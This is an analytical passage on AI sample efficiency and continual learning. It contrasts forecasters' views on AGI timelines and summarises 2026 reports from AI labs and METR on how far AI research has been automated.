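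At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour days come to about 2 million words, or 2.7 million tokens. A context of a million tokens would hold roughly the first two months, so fitting all six is achievable. But much of what an editor learns, such as which cut made Patel wince, may never have appeared in any text.

Automating work full of unforeseen cases requires *robustness*, and the difficulty depends on who catches the mistakes. If a model saves a firm $80,000 a year in a job but makes one uncaught error a year that costs $100,000, the firm loses money. Where a colleague or a test suite can easily check each result, the same model is worth using. Patel counts software engineering among the jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data, which is one reason he doesn't expect engineers to disappear soon.

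Most jobs combine these kinds of work, so a model can take over many of a job's tasks without taking over the whole job. The LessWrong writer expects uneven progress for a similar reason, with superhuman AI programmers arriving well before agents that have a lasting memory of their own experience.

### What forecasters conclude from the same gap

Patel's forecast follows from his view that data drives most progress. He treats even reinforcement learning as a way of making data, with the successful attempts as the examples. If he is right, each further skill depends on people who can demonstrate and grade it. One reader of his essay concluded that labour supply would then limit progress, since rare experts are harder to multiply than chips. Patel's evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. This is weak evidence, because copying a result is usually easier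 than getting it first, and rivals also learn about training methods from published papers and from the staff they hire.

In June 2026 Patel said he would bet that demand for human software engineers will have risen by 2028, largely because AI makes them more productive. Amodei describes a progression in which models first write 90% of the code, then do 90% of an engineer's present tasks, and eventually cut demand for engineers by 90%. He thinks the last stage will come but gave Patel no date for it, so Patel could win his bet and Amodei could still be right later. A win would also be weak evidence about sample efficiency, because cheaper software can raise demand for engineers whether the models learn quickly or slowly.

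Patel makes a sharper argument against short timelines in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*: if a human-like learner were close, there would be no point in training skills into models one by one on tasks with checkable outcomes. A model that could learn spreadsheets on the job, for example, would not need to be trained on them beforehand. Amodei replies that these tasks are not meant to cover every skill. He recalls that GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow range of fiction and generalized badly, whereas GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had taught it, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way. Goddard and colleagues' work with small transformers gives this some support.

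Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people and calls this a real puzzle, but thinks it probably doesn't matter. He places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. He thinks the two together "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, and he put the chance of reaching that within ten years at 90%. He guessed, at about even odds, that a system as good as a video editor with six months' experience was one to three years away. Patel objected that context lengths had hardly grown in two years and that users report worse results when contexts get very long. Amodei considers that an engineering problem, and thinks there is a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. His company sells these models, and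 he was less certain about his short timeline than about the ten-year one.

Yarrow Bouchard, whose views the LessWrong essay contrasts with Byrnes's, starts from the same gap and puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 well below one in a thousand. Bouchard defines general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little new data, not as a large stock of slowly acquired skills. AlphaStar might beat a professional in five games, but over a hundred games in a month the professional would find AlphaStar's weaknesses while its weights stayed the same. Bouchard argues that more data can't make up for this, because for much human work the data doesn't exist. Therapists seldom record their sessions, and negotiators work in private. Where the work keeps changing, old data soon stops applying.

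This argument is strong for weight updates but weaker for in-context learning, where GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. Bouchard also wrote in late 2025 that models could not learn from video the way they learn from text, although Dreamer 4 had already learned a good part of Minecraft from recordings. The estimate of one in a thousand leaves very little room for surprises like Astra's result. But therapy and closed-door negotiation are still poorly recorded.

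Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current systems lack something fundamental, and told the essay's writer that their positions looked compatible to him. The writer now describes them as drawing opposite conclusions about risk and timelines from that shared premise, because they differ on what kind of thing is missing. If AGI requires an algorithm that could train on one gaming processor, as Byrnes guesses, then today's data requirements don't show that it is far off, and rules restricting large data centers might not cover it. The LessWrong writer thinks training would take at least a thousand times the computing power of the best consumer processor, so such rules would still be effective.

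A commenter on the essay combines the two outlooks, expecting AGI to follow from present methods as models grow from ten trillion to a quadrillion parameters, but a "hobbled" kind that learns deep skills slowly and so doesn't lead quickly to superintelligence. The missing breakthrough could come at any time, and developers might then bring it to full scale within a year, as they did with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks during 2025. Because nobody has had the idea yet, forecasters have very little to extrapolate from, whether they predict it for next year or for 2050.

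### Automating AI research first

According to Patel, AI laboratories plan to handle work that training can't cover by automating AI research and having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. One reader of his essay called this circular, because systems that lack human-like learning would have to discover it. Another replied that an inefficient searcher can still find an efficient method, but would need more resources to do so. The second reader's logic holds, since evolution cannot learn yet produced creatures that can, but it doesn't establish how many resources the search would take.

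Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the plan. Its author expects AI to first match human researchers by drawing on millions of documents about today's methods, while still learning less efficiently than humans do. AI would then speed up its own improvement inside a data center and eventually find an algorithm that learns from as little data as people need. The author argues that this algorithm would also work outside the data center. The algorithm that trains a network to play chess can also train one to play Go, even though the chess network itself can't play Go, and the transformer spread from text to images and robots. Developers could invent a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, and keep only what transfers.

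Those examples are methods that succeeded, and people forget most of the ones that failed. EMPA learned quickly only in games that suited its vocabulary, and the advantage of pretraining on cellular automata disappeared by a billion tokens of text. An automated laboratory would find many methods with similar limits. It could use small networks to screen ideas with little compute, but it would still need to run large tests of the ideas that passed.

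The research needs all four capacities to different degrees. Models already have a strong prior about existing methods. They can adapt to last night's results by reading them, and code and logs preserve much of what a human researcher would have to remember. Robustness is harder, because a researcher has to judge ideas unlike anything in the literature. Forethought calls this problem a "paradigm tax". When AI invents a successor to the transformer, no tutorials or codebases will explain it, so the system may be worse at using its own invention than it was at using the transformer. Developers could generate the missing examples, though this would take resources. Forethought expects this and the other data shortages to slow the process, probably by less than a factor of two.

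The rest of the economy would come next. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience per occupation. A learner as efficient as a human would need much less, and could learn an unusual job by shadowing the only person who does it. Firms that won't share their data could have a model trained exclusively for them. This reverses the calculation for the ten posts, because a model that costs no more to train than a person doesn't need 1,000 customers. The Forethought author guesses that AI could learn most work in competitive industries within a year, though employees, laws and distrust of the AI company might delay it.

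AI laboratories have begun to report their progress in automating research. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Later that month Anthropic said that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figures come from Claude models' own ratings of a sample of about 15,000 tasks.

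*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that from March to October, the share of research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work of four to eight hours. Better models may not account for the whole rise, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for model-serving systems.

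iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. This matters for Patel's data thesis because, as long as agents fail at most of this work, people have to keep building the exercises that models learn from.

OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an exception. One researcher said that the company's agent Codex identified key insights while the two worked together on pre-training GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence against Bouchard's view that a system unable to adapt from little data could not do research at all, but it is one researcher's account, and colleagues complained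 that agents lack research taste.

The strongest outside evidence comes from METR, an independent AI evaluator that spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. If they are right, most of that gain doesn't reach the finished models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic redacted much of the data, so outsiders can't easily check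 METR's results. OpenAI's acceleration looks smaller. iXBT reports that OpenAI measured a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a version of Epoch AI's capability index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

These figures measure what models can do and how fast that grows, but they would look the same whether the new models learned from fewer examples or developers had supplied more. Patel sees little sign that training has become more sample-efficient in recent years. Forethought's author, who expects automated research to solve the problem, also finds it unclear how much sample efficiency has improved.
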